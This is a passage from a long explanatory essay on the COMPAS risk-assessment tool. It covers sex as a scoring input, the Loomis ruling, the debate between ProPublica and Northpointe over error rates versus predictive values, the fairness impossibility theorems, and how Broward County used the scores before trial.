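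Northpointe sold a separate assessment for women, but Larson and colleagues report that Broward didn't use it. A separate assessment can weight inputs such as a prior arrest or a lost job by how well they predict reoffending among women, whereas a separate norm group only changes whom a woman is ranked against.

One objection to counting sex is that a man would get a higher score than a woman with exactly the same history because he is a man. He can't change his sex, and the added risk comes from an average for men as a group. The legal scholar Sonja Starr adds that a tool that counts sex will score men higher even in settings where men and women pose similar risks, because it applies an average taken over all cases. The strength of the objection depends partly on how the score is used. A sex-specific score is easier to accept for assigning drug treatment than for deciding who stays in jail.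 But in the example above, counting sex would raise each man's estimate by 3 points and lower each woman's by 12, so leaving it out would keep some women in jail who would otherwise go home.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took up this dispute in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in La Crosse County to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The judge mentioned the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation. The sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

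Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, its score described a group instead of him, and it took sex into account. The last point had a strong precedent in *State v. Harris* (2010), in which the same court had ruled that due process forbids a judge to base a sentence on the defendant's gender. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that relying on such a score "amounts to punishing the offender for being male". He also cited *Craig v. Boren*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court did so despite statistics showing that young men drove drunk more often.

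Loomis said that COMPAS counted sex as a risk factor. The State said that the corrections department used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. Nobody in the courtroom could establish how the score used sex because the formula was a trade secret, and the court did not settle the question.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis anyway. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that a tool that fails to distinguish men from women "will misclassify both genders". She concluded that counting sex made the score more accurate, which served both defendants and courts, and that it had no discriminatory purpose. Loomis had also failed to show that the sentencing judge relied on his sex. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

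The court's reasoning about accuracy fits Loomis's account of the software better than the State's. If the State was right, comparing Loomis only with other men probably lowered his score, because men's raw scores are likely to be higher than women's. By the same logic, a woman would get a higher decile than a man with the same raw score, although her risk is lower. Ranking people within their own sex is defensible, but it doesn't correct the error the court was worried about unless judges also read the deciles differently for each sex.

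The court attached conditions to the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether a person can safely be supervised in the community, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and warn the judge that:

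- the company has kept the weights and the scoring method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- the comparison is with a national sample, no study has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and renorming
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

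A Wisconsin judge sentencing a woman with a score of 9 would learn from the warnings that her race might affect how to read the score, but none of the warnings mentions sex. Bradley's opinion cites Larson and colleagues' findings on race, but its discussion of gender omits the same article's figures for high-risk women and men.

The ruling covers only sentencing, the one use of COMPAS that Loomis challenged, and a Wisconsin decision doesn't bind a Florida bail judge. Its main limit, that the score may not determine whether someone is incarcerated, would also be hard to apply at a bail hearing, where the judge is deciding whether to keep someone in jail.

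### Why the law treats race differently

*Harris* names both race and gender as improper grounds for a sentence, but they played very different roles in *Loomis*. Both sides said the software used sex, and the court approved of this because it improved accuracy. Race is not an input, and it came up only as a concern about the results, which the court addressed with a warning.

Accuracy alone can't explain why race and sex are treated differently. Larson and colleagues found that Black defendants had more new arrests than others in every risk category, so a score that included race would probably predict arrests slightly better and would raise Black defendants' scores. American courts apply a stricter test to racial classifications than to classifications by sex. The arrest records that would justify including race may also reflect unequal policing.

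The constitutional question remains open even for sex. Bradley noted that Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, the kind that succeeded in *Craig v. Boren*, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that he might well have won on that ground, because current doctrine strongly disfavors any explicit classification by sex. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose work the review discusses, thinks that result would have been wrong. She argues that taking sex out of the formula would harm women and so compound an existing injustice, since most injustice based on gender has been done to them. Her principle also gives a reason to treat race differently, because adding race to the formula would burden the group that has already suffered most from racial injustice.

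### Race and sex together

Results for women as a whole can hide differences among them. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, divided ProPublica's violence sample of 4,020 people by race and sex. Their counts give these figures for the six largest groups with a named race:

| | People | Medium or high violence score | Of those, share with a new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
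| Black men | 1,525 | 41% | 37% |
| White men | 1,123 | 19% | 26% |
| Hispanic men | 294 | 22% | 15% |
| Black women | 393 | 25% | 19% |
| White women | 336 | 15% | 16% |
| Hispanic women | 61 | 8% | 0% |

The figures in the last column are all too high because this sample contains too many violent recidivists, but the comparison between groups is still informative. Across all races, 16% of the women with a violence warning had a violent arrest, compared with 34% of the men. So although women get lower violence scores than men with similar records, their scores are still too high for a warning to indicate the same risk of violent arrest as it does for men.

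Gursoy and Kakadiaris sorted each group's members into four cells by whether they had a warning and whether they had a violent arrest, then tested whether the proportions differed between groups. They measured the difference with Cramér's V, which is similar to the correlation coefficient but runs from 0 to 1 and works for more than two groups. It was 0.12 for sex, 0.13 for race and 0.16 for the combined groups. They call all three small but statistically significant, and conclude that COMPAS is unfair. The test does not justify that conclusion, because it also picks up differences in the arrests. Even a score that predicted every violent arrest perfectly would fail the test if men had more such arrests than women.

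They also found that Black men were at a significant disadvantage in false warnings and Black women were not. The result for Black women depends on the comparison group. The follow-up test compares each group with the whole sample, which is mostly men, and Black women come out near the average. But they do worse than white women. Among women without a violent arrest, 23% of Black women (81 of 346) had a warning, compared with 13% of white women (41 of 313). That gap is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

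The data can't support any conclusion about the smallest groups. Only five of the 61 Hispanic women had a violence warning. None of the five had a violent arrest, but if the true rate were 20%, a group of five would have none about a third of the time. The sample has one Asian woman and no Native American women. The larger sample for the recidivism score hardly helps. Its 1,175 women include 549 Black, 482 white and 82 Hispanic women, but only two Asian and two Native American women, according to the counts in Responsibly.

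## Equal error rates or equal predictive values

ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite verdicts on the COMPAS recidivism score from the same eight numbers, the counts of Black and white defendants in the two-year file:

| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

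Larson and colleagues compared the scores of defendants with the same outcome. Of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 44.8%. For white defendants, the rate was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest who had a low score, was higher for white defendants (47.7%) than for Black defendants (28.0%).

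Northpointe's 2016 reply, *COMPAS Risk Scales*, by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, compared the outcomes of people with the same score. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, 1,369 had a new arrest, a positive predictive value of 63%. For white defendants it was 505 of 854, or 59%. The score also ranks people about equally well within each race. Larson and colleagues themselves found a concordance of 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Using a different method, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found 69% and 70% in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

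Both sets of figures are correct. The dispute is about which of them measures bias.

### The court's view and the defendant's

Northpointe called the error rates "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The false positive rate is calculated among people who had no new arrest within two years, and a judge at a bail hearing can't yet know who those people will be. The judge does know the defendant's score, and so can use the predictive value, which is the share of people with a given label who have a new arrest. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, add that if the same score meant different risks for Black and white defendants, a judge would have an incentive to treat them differently.

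ProPublica answered that the score looks different to defendants, especially those it wrongly marks as future criminals. It quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who thought such a system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and still be biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, said that due process exists to prevent false accusations.

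The reply mixes up the two measures at one point. It describes 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk", but 1,488 is the number of white defendants without a new arrest, most of whom had low scores. Among white defendants with a medium or high score, 41% had no new arrest, not 23%.

ProPublica also argued that COMPAS gave medium or high scores to too many Black defendants and too few white defendants. Among Black defendants, 59% had a medium or high score and 51% had a new arrest, while among white defendants the figures were 35% and 39%. The claim about white defendants depends on the 998 recidivists who don't belong in the file. Without them, the figures are 57% and 43% for Black defendants and 32% and 30% for white defendants. By this standard, COMPAS gave medium or high scores to slightly too many white defendants and far too many Black defendants.

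Flores and colleagues, who work in criminal justice research and the federal courts, used the definition of bias in the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. A test is biased under those standards if the same score predicts different results for different groups, and a difference in average scores is not enough. They fitted a logistic regression to data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and found that each extra decile multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30, a factor that did not differ significantly between the races. Among defendants of the same score, age and sex, the odds were 1.09 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, a difference that chance could explain.

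Their simpler figures are a little less tidy:

| Share with a new arrest | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 29% | 35% |
| Medium score | 53% | 56% |
| High score | 73% | 75% |

The six-point gap among low scorers is more than three times its standard error. It probably arises partly because Black defendants in the low category have more 3s and 4s and fewer 1s. The regression also holds age and sex constant, so it doesn't quite test whether a score means the same thing to a judge who sees only the score.

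Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica for applying a scale meant for people on probation to people awaiting trial, as Broward County did, and for merging three risk categories into two. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 5% for white defendants and 14% for Black defendants. They present this as a somewhat different pattern, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from about two to nearly three.

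They did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They feared that a flawed accusation of bias would discredit tools that might help reduce imprisonment, and that courts would go back to unaided human judgement, which may be more biased.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures constrain each other. Her formula follows from the definitions alone. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and call a medium or high score a warning:

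- The number of people with a new arrest is p × N. Of these, p × N × (1 − FNR) had a warning, where FNR is the false negative rate.
- A share PPV of all warnings is correct, where PPV is the positive predictive value. For each correct warning there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones.
- Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false warnings. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR.

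The N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rates in the two-year file are 0.514 for Black and 0.394 for white defendants. With the other figures from the table, the formula reproduces ProPublica's results:

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

white defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Now suppose that COMPAS had treated the groups equally on two of the measures, with a predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.374 for both, the averages for the whole file. The last two factors are then the same for everyone, and their product is 0.400:

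Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.400 = 42%

white defendants: 0.649 × 0.400 = 26%

A gap of 16 percentage points remains because the odds of a new arrest are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, so their false positive rate has to be higher in the same proportion. The actual gap is wider, at 21 points, mainly because the score flags 72% of the Black defendants who have a new arrest and only 52% of the white ones.

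An agency can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova considers keeping the predictive value at 59% for both races and lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise from 28% to about 70%, so the score would miss most Black defendants who reoffend.

Equalising both error rates is less destructive, and Chouldechova thinks it may be preferable in some cases. If both races had the file's average false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37%, the predictive value of a warning would be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, widening the gap from 4 points to 11. A judge would then need to know a defendant's race to interpret a warning, and Northpointe and Flores and colleagues would call that bias. An agency could equalise the error rates with a different score or with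 separate cut-offs for each race.

### The corrected figures

Barenstein repeated the comparison by race without the misplaced recidivists:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

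ProPublica's finding still holds after the correction, but Northpointe's is somewhat weaker because the gap in predictive values grows from four points to six. The original gap is just under two standard errors, so it could be chance, but the corrected gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If anything, this gap favours Black defendants, because a white defendant with a warning was less likely to be arrested again than a Black defendant with one.

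Chouldechova points out that a score can be calibrated at every level and still have unequal predictive values above a cut-off, if one group has more people far above it. Black defendants have more of the highest COMPAS scores. So COMPAS may be close to calibrated, with each decile meaning about the same thing for both races, even though its broad "medium or high" label is not equally predictive.

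### The theorem about probabilities

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no warning. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They ask for three things:

- calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.3, 30% have a new arrest, in each group separately
- balance for the negative class: people who will have no new arrest get the same average score in both groups
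- balance for the positive class: people who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups

They assume that whoever assigns the scores knows exactly how often people with each combination of recorded facts are arrested again. They also assume that people with the same facts have the same risk whatever their group, and they allow scores to be assigned partly by chance. A real developer has a harder task, having to estimate the risks from limited data. Even under these generous assumptions, all three conditions can hold together only if the facts allow perfect prediction or the two groups have the same base rate.

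A short calculation shows why. Call the average score y for people who will have a new arrest and x for people who won't. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to its number of new arrests, so the group's average score equals its base rate p:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. With the corrected base rates, x must equal 0.75 × (1 − y) for Black defendants and 0.43 × (1 − y) for white ones. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many scores would satisfy them, including a useless one that gives everyone the base rate.

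The theorem applies to COMPAS deciles, which are ranks, only once somebody converts each decile into a rate of new arrests. It also applies to judges, because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the probabilities. Replacing the software with human estimates of risk would therefore not remove the conflict.

Later results rule out some apparent ways to avoid this conflict. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Stewart and others showed in 2024 that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration. *The Pokémon Theorem* itself shows that when base rates differ, removing every trace of group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes all the predictive information. For example, if a yes-or-no warning has the same error rates for both races but their base rates differ, the races can receive warnings at the same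 rate only if the warning predicts nothing, because people with and without a later arrest must be equally likely to get one.

### How large the gap has to be

Northpointe described the racial pattern in the errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules". Chouldechova's identity only partly supports this. When base rates differ and predictive values are equal, some difference in error rates is unavoidable, but its size depends on how accurate the score is.

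Suppose a much better tool had a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both races. With the corrected base rates, its false positive rates would be 15% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, a gap of 6 points instead of 21. Part of the gap that looks mathematically necessary is therefore due to weak prediction. This isn't a practical remedy, though, because no pretrial tool seems to come near that performance.

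Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made this exact. Their result requires only that a score be calibrated for the population as a whole. For Black and white defendants it becomes:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (Black share of people with a new arrest − Black share of people without one)

Imbalance is the difference between the average scores of Black and white people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between their rates of new arrest at the same score. Both are weighted averages, in which a score or outcome gets more weight if it is common and includes many people of each race. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. If this budget isn't zero, imbalance and miscalibration can't both be zero, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows as a special case.

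Among the Black and white defendants in the corrected file, for example, 24% of low scorers and 53% of the others had a new arrest. If the score is taken to express those two probabilities, its mean squared error is 0.215. Black defendants make up 67.6% of the people with a new arrest and 54.7% of the people without one, a difference of 0.129, so the budget is 0.215 × 0.129, or 0.028. About 52% of it is imbalance and 48% is miscalibration.

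When reduced to two labels, COMPAS therefore falls short on both kinds of fairness, by similar amounts on this scale. Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome, an imbalance that works against them. They also have more new arrests than white defendants with the same label, so the miscalibration works in their favour. The miscalibration would probably be smaller with ten deciles instead of two labels.

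A more accurate score has less total unfairness. An adjustment that leaves accuracy and overall calibration unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to the other, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. On benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness interventions mostly moved unfairness between the terms. Because the identity adds signed quantities, however, a disadvantage at one score can cancel an advantage at another, so the total can be small even when some people are treated unfairly.

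Other researchers have examined whether the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and others, which found that several criteria can hold at once if an agency tolerates small departures from each. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a score can sometimes be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. Chouldechova's identity implies that the predictive values of those decisions would still differ.

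*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people decide whether to obey the law partly based on how a rule will classify them, a suitable rule can equalize both error rates and predictive values across groups. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if the groups end up with equal base rates. This seems unlikely with COMPAS because its formula is secret, and defendants can't easily respond to a rule they don't know.

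### Spread of risk or treatment of individuals

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal false positive rates are a poor sign of unfair treatment. A group's false positive rate depends both on how each person is scored and on how many people in the group are close to the cut-off or far above it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

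Imagine a score that knows everyone's true risk, which is either 20% or 60%, and gives a warning to everyone at 60%. Two groups of 1,000 people differ only in how many members carry the higher risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all with a warning | 600 | 300 |
| People with a 20% risk, none with a warning | 400 | 700 |
| Base rate | 44% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
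| False positive rate | 43% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 44% |

The results closely resemble Broward's, even though every person's risk score is correct and is calculated without using group membership. Raising group B's false positive rate to 43% would mean giving warnings to 214 of its 700 low-risk members. Lowering group A's rate to 18% would mean withdrawing the warnings of 353 of its 600 high-risk members. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to such adjustments because they can harm members of both groups. They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

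The example proves that a gap in false positive rates isn't enough to show that a score is discriminatory. It doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because COMPAS scores are far from exact measures of anyone's true risk. Calibration wouldn't show that either, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain with the case of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that wants to turn away minority applicants could rate everyone by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If residents of different races default at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but it still lets the bank reject creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A developer could produce the same result by carelessly leaving out important facts.

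Calibration and equal error rates can thus each be misleading about how a score treats individuals. A better test would be whether COMPAS fails to use available facts that separate low-risk from high-risk defendants, and whether it does so more for one race. The public file isn't well suited to this test because it lacks many of the score's inputs.

### Arrests instead of crimes

The infra-marginality argument depends on the assumption that the groups differ in risk. In Broward, the evidence for this is arrests. Flores and colleagues write that racial differences in rearrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", and their data can't separate the two. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so if police catch offenders of one race more often, every comparison in this dispute may be misleading.

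Suppose, as an extreme case, that Black and white defendants in fact reoffend at the same rate. The criteria would then no longer conflict, because the conflict requires unequal base rates. But COMPAS would look worse. It gave a warning to 57% of the Black defendants in the corrected file and 32% of the white ones, and with equal base rates a gap that large requires unequal error rates. Northpointe could no longer attribute those unequal error rates to differences in risk, so its defence depends on at least a good part of the recorded difference in reoffending being real.

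Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem, which they call label bias, and see no easy solution. They mention the common practice of predicting violent offences instead, but ProPublica's table for the violence score shows the same pattern:

| Violence score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new violent arrest | 14% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 38% | 63% |
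| Positive predictive value | 21% | 17% |

This is some evidence that arrests for minor offences don't create the whole disparity, though arrests for violence may depend on race too.

### The burden of a false warning

The other reply to Corbett-Davies and Goel is that unequal error rates still matter even though the groups differ in risk. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble loses the same days in jail whether the high score came from a biased formula or from an unbiased one with little information.

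Chouldechova calculated how error rates turn into penalties. If everyone with a warning gets a longer penalty than everyone else, the average racial difference among people who don't reoffend is:

difference = (longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (Black false positive rate − white false positive rate)

If a court held everyone with a warning for 30 days and released the rest at once, Black defendants with no later arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail (30 × 0.214) than white defendants with no later arrest. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, the difference would be 5.9 days. This rule is hypothetical, and no judge has to follow the score this mechanically. Chouldechova tested hypothetical rules based on Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges and found longer average sentences for Black defendants at every charge level except the most serious, where there were too few cases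 to tell.

Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a warning were about 2.65 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. False positive rates also differed by race among people with few priors or only a misdemeanour charge.

Equal error rates matter most when a high score can lead to detention. Chouldechova notes that the federal courts' risk tool is used partly to direct people to help, where a high score can be a benefit.

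### Choosing a measure for a decision

Some recent work chooses a fairness measure to suit the decision instead of seeking one correct definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, while a clinical score that a physician reads with a single threshold in mind needs calibration. For detention it favours equal false positive rates, citing due process, because each false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended. On this view, ProPublica chose the right measure for a bail hearing, though the same COMPAS score might need to meet a different standard in a probation office.

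That is persuasive about what is at stake, but it doesn't answer the infra-marginality argument. A county could equalize false positive rates by detaining more low-risk white defendants, which would help no Black defendant. False positive rates are more useful for showing who is harmed by mistakes than as a target.

Elzayn and Goldin find a moral principle behind each side. Balance reflects the idea that people who are alike in the relevant respect should get the same treatment. Without calibration, a decision based on the score is systematically less justified for one group than for the other. They cite work by Deborah Hellman (2025) and an earlier article by the philosopher Brian Hedden as examples of literature that treats calibration as an important part of fairness. They also think that both kinds of unfairness come in degrees. If so, the impossibility theorem is somewhat less troubling,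 because an agency has to decide how much of each kind to accept, rather than whether a score is simply fair or unfair.

Long (2020), a philosopher, argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness. His argument calls into question the dilemma between calibration and equal false positive rates, which assumes that both capture something important about fairness. If he is right, a gap in false positive rates may still be a reason to improve a tool or use it less, but it isn't in itself an injustice.

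Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* sets out at least seven ways to compare a tool's results across races. One of them, the equal rate of correct classification, favours Northpointe, since COMPAS correctly classified 64% of Black and 67% of white defendants in the two-year file. Another, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, favours ProPublica. In the corrected file there were 805 false warnings and 375 missed recidivists among Black defendants, or 2.1 false warnings for each miss. Among white defendants there were 349 and 314, or 1.1. If a county treats this ratio as the number of needless warnings it will accept to avoid one missed recidivist, it accepted nearly twice as many when the defendants were Black. But a single cut-off can produce unequal ratios even when it treats people of equal risk alike, as it does for the two groups in the invented example.

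## How Broward County used the score before trial

The harm a false warning does depends on how a court uses the score. Broward County bought COMPAS to release people from its crowded jails. A court-appointed monitor had overseen the jails since 1994 under the settlement of a lawsuit that inmates brought in the 1970s. In 2008, according to Angwin and colleagues, the sheriff's office chose not to build another jail and began using risk scores to find defendants who could wait for trial at home.

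David Scharf, who ran the sheriff's community programmes, told the reporters that the county had chosen Northpointe's software for its ease of use and the "simple yet effective charts and graphs" it gave judges. The software cost about $22,000 a year. He did not cite accuracy as a reason, and the county had no local evidence of it when the interviews began in May 2008. The sheriff's office later paid for an evaluation. Florida State University's *Broward County Jail Forecast, Risk Assessment Evaluation, and Cost-Benefit Analysis* lists a grant of $149,963 for the project, which also included a ten-year forecast of the jail population. The evaluation came out in September 2010, when judges had been seeing scores for well over a year.

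Broward kept COMPAS out of sentencing. Scharf said the county didn't think the risk factors had any bearing on a sentence.

### Interviews in the main jail

About sixteen employees of the sheriff's pretrial division conducted the COMPAS interviews. Blomberg and colleagues describe the routine in 2010. Staff saw defendants in the main jail four times a day, once in the middle of the morning and three times between late evening and 4 a.m. An assessment took about twenty minutes, including a search of criminal and driving records. About half the information came from those records and the rest from the defendant. Staff afterwards checked answers that the defendant couldn't verify.

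A first appearance hearing has to take place within 24 hours of arrest, which would explain the odd hours. Of the people with scores, 69% were scored on the day they went to jail or the day after. Some of the others were probably scored for a later bond hearing, since any of the county's forty trial judges could ask for an assessment.

Assessments done this fast can miss information. James Rivelli, a 54-year-old arrested for shoplifting, had a record that included aggravated assault and drug trafficking, and had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison. He received a low score of 3 and guessed that Broward hadn't counted his Massachusetts record, although the assessment is supposed to cover criminal records from the whole country. His age may explain the score just as well, but he couldn't find out without the formula.

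The interview also covered housing, work and education. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) examined how one social fact, a defendant's neighbourhood, affects predictions, using data on Broward's pretrial defendants from 2013 to 2016. Adding neighbourhood information barely improved the predictions, but it substantially widened the gaps in scores and false positive rates between races and between richer and poorer defendants.

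### Who had no score

Angwin and colleagues write that Broward scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people charged with murder and other capital crimes. The 2010 study gives a much longer list of people who went without:

- people booked at the three satellite jails, where the pretrial division had no staff
- some women, whom the sheriff moved to the women's jail
- people with severe medical or psychiatric problems
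- people who refused, or who were too drunk or violent to answer
- people whose bond was so low that they would probably pay it and leave
- people whom the booking desk released with a notice to appear in court

Lockdowns, shift changes and the building itself also interfered with interviews, because a deputy had to escort and guard every defendant who went to one.

The study's counts suggest that most people who passed through the jail had no score. The sheriff's records show 94,253 bookings between January 2009 and 22 June 2010, or about 64,000 a year. Pretrial staff completed 9,408 assessments in 2009, about one for every seven bookings. Coverage may have improved later, but ProPublica received scores for only 11,757 pretrial defendants from 2013 and 2014 combined. *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), an annual review by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, lists Broward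 among six counties that each had more than 30,000 arrests in 2024. Unless arrests were far rarer a decade earlier, "nearly everyone" can only refer to people still in the main jail awaiting a hearing.

The well-known Broward County dataset leaves out many people arrested in less serious cases, who went home before anyone could interview them, and some arrested in serious cases.

### What reached the judge

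The judge saw the recidivism, violence and failure-to-appear scores as three sliding bars. The pretrial division also combined the three into one number, which determined how closely it would supervise a defendant after release:

- 1 to 5: a phone call every week and a visit every other month
- 6 or 7: two calls a week, a monthly visit and regular contact with a case manager
- 8 to 10: a recommendation for electronic monitoring

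Blomberg and colleagues don't explain how the division combined the scores. A defendant with scores of 8, 3 and 1 would only have to phone once a week if the division took the average, but would have to wear an ankle monitor if it took the highest. The protocol assigned a form of release to every score, including a 10.

Judge John Hurley took over the first appearance hearings in March 2009 and oversaw most of the county's pretrial release decisions. In 2010 Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much he relied on the scores. He told ProPublica in 2016 that the scores had helped him when he was new to the job, but that he now preferred his own judgement: "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years." He looked instead at the criminal record, the type of crime, ties to the community and any missed hearings.

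He recalled that he stopped relying on the scores around 2014. ProPublica's file, the most studied dataset in algorithmic fairness, covers people scored in 2013 and 2014. If this one man's memory was right, many of those scores may have had little influence on the judge who received them. But two of the facts he named, the record and the missed hearings, are also typical inputs to risk scores, so he could have ignored COMPAS and still reached similar conclusions.

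Pretrial staff told OPPAGA that judges elsewhere in Florida also differ in how much they rely on screening information, and in 11 counties with pretrial programmes, the programmes give judges no risk assessment.

### Borden and Prater

ProPublica opened its article with two Broward defendants. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter in the spring of 2014, then dropped them when a woman came running. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when he shoplifted tools worth $86.35, and he had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Prater low risk and Borden high risk, with a score of 8 in ProPublica's graphic. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

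The two cases show that COMPAS could rank two people in the wrong order and could rate a teenager with a minor record as a higher risk than a man with convictions for armed robbery. They can't show that race was the reason, because Borden was 23 years younger than Prater and COMPAS weighs age heavily. It might have ranked two people of the same race with these ages and records in the same order.

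Two cases also can't show how common such errors are, especially when reporters choose them after the outcomes are known. The corrected file, without the 998 misplaced recidivists, has 805 Black defendants with a medium or high score and no new arrest, and 314 white defendants with a low score and a new arrest. Those groups could supply 252,770 pairs like Borden and Prater (805 × 314). The file could also supply 130,875 pairs (349 × 375) for the opposite story, with a white defendant wrongly flagged and a Black defendant wrongly cleared. The article's pair is therefore of the more common kind.

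It is also unclear whether the score affected Borden's bond. The recommended bond for her and her friend, Sade Jones, was $0, but Hurley raised it to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. Jones had never been arrested and was rated medium risk. Hurley said he often released first-time and low-level offenders without bond, but he didn't remember this case and couldn't say whether the scores had influenced him.

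### A two-year forecast for a wait of months

The recidivism scale forecasts any new offence over two years, while the bail judge is concerned with flight and danger in the months before trial. Blomberg and colleagues provide a way to see how much the difference matters, because they followed people released before trial over several shorter periods:

| | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
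| New arrest within 1 month | 2.7% | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| New arrest within 6 months | 11.3% | 25.3% | 42.1% |
| New arrest within 12 months | 18.1% | 38.4% | 61.0% |
| Missed hearing within 1 month | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Missed hearing within 6 months | 9.0% | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| Missed hearing within 12 months | 11.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

The first three rows sort people by the recidivism score and the last three by the failure-to-appear score. All the figures describe people who were released by a judge or paid a bond, so they may not hold for those who stayed in jail.

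Despite its long horizon, the recidivism score seems to have ranked people at least as well over short periods. High scorers were arrested about five times as often as low scorers in the first month and a little over three times as often in the first year. But the size of the risk that "high" represents depends on the period. People with that label had a 13% chance of a new arrest within one month and a 61% chance within twelve. For a judge who expects a case to end in two months, the relevant figure is 21%.

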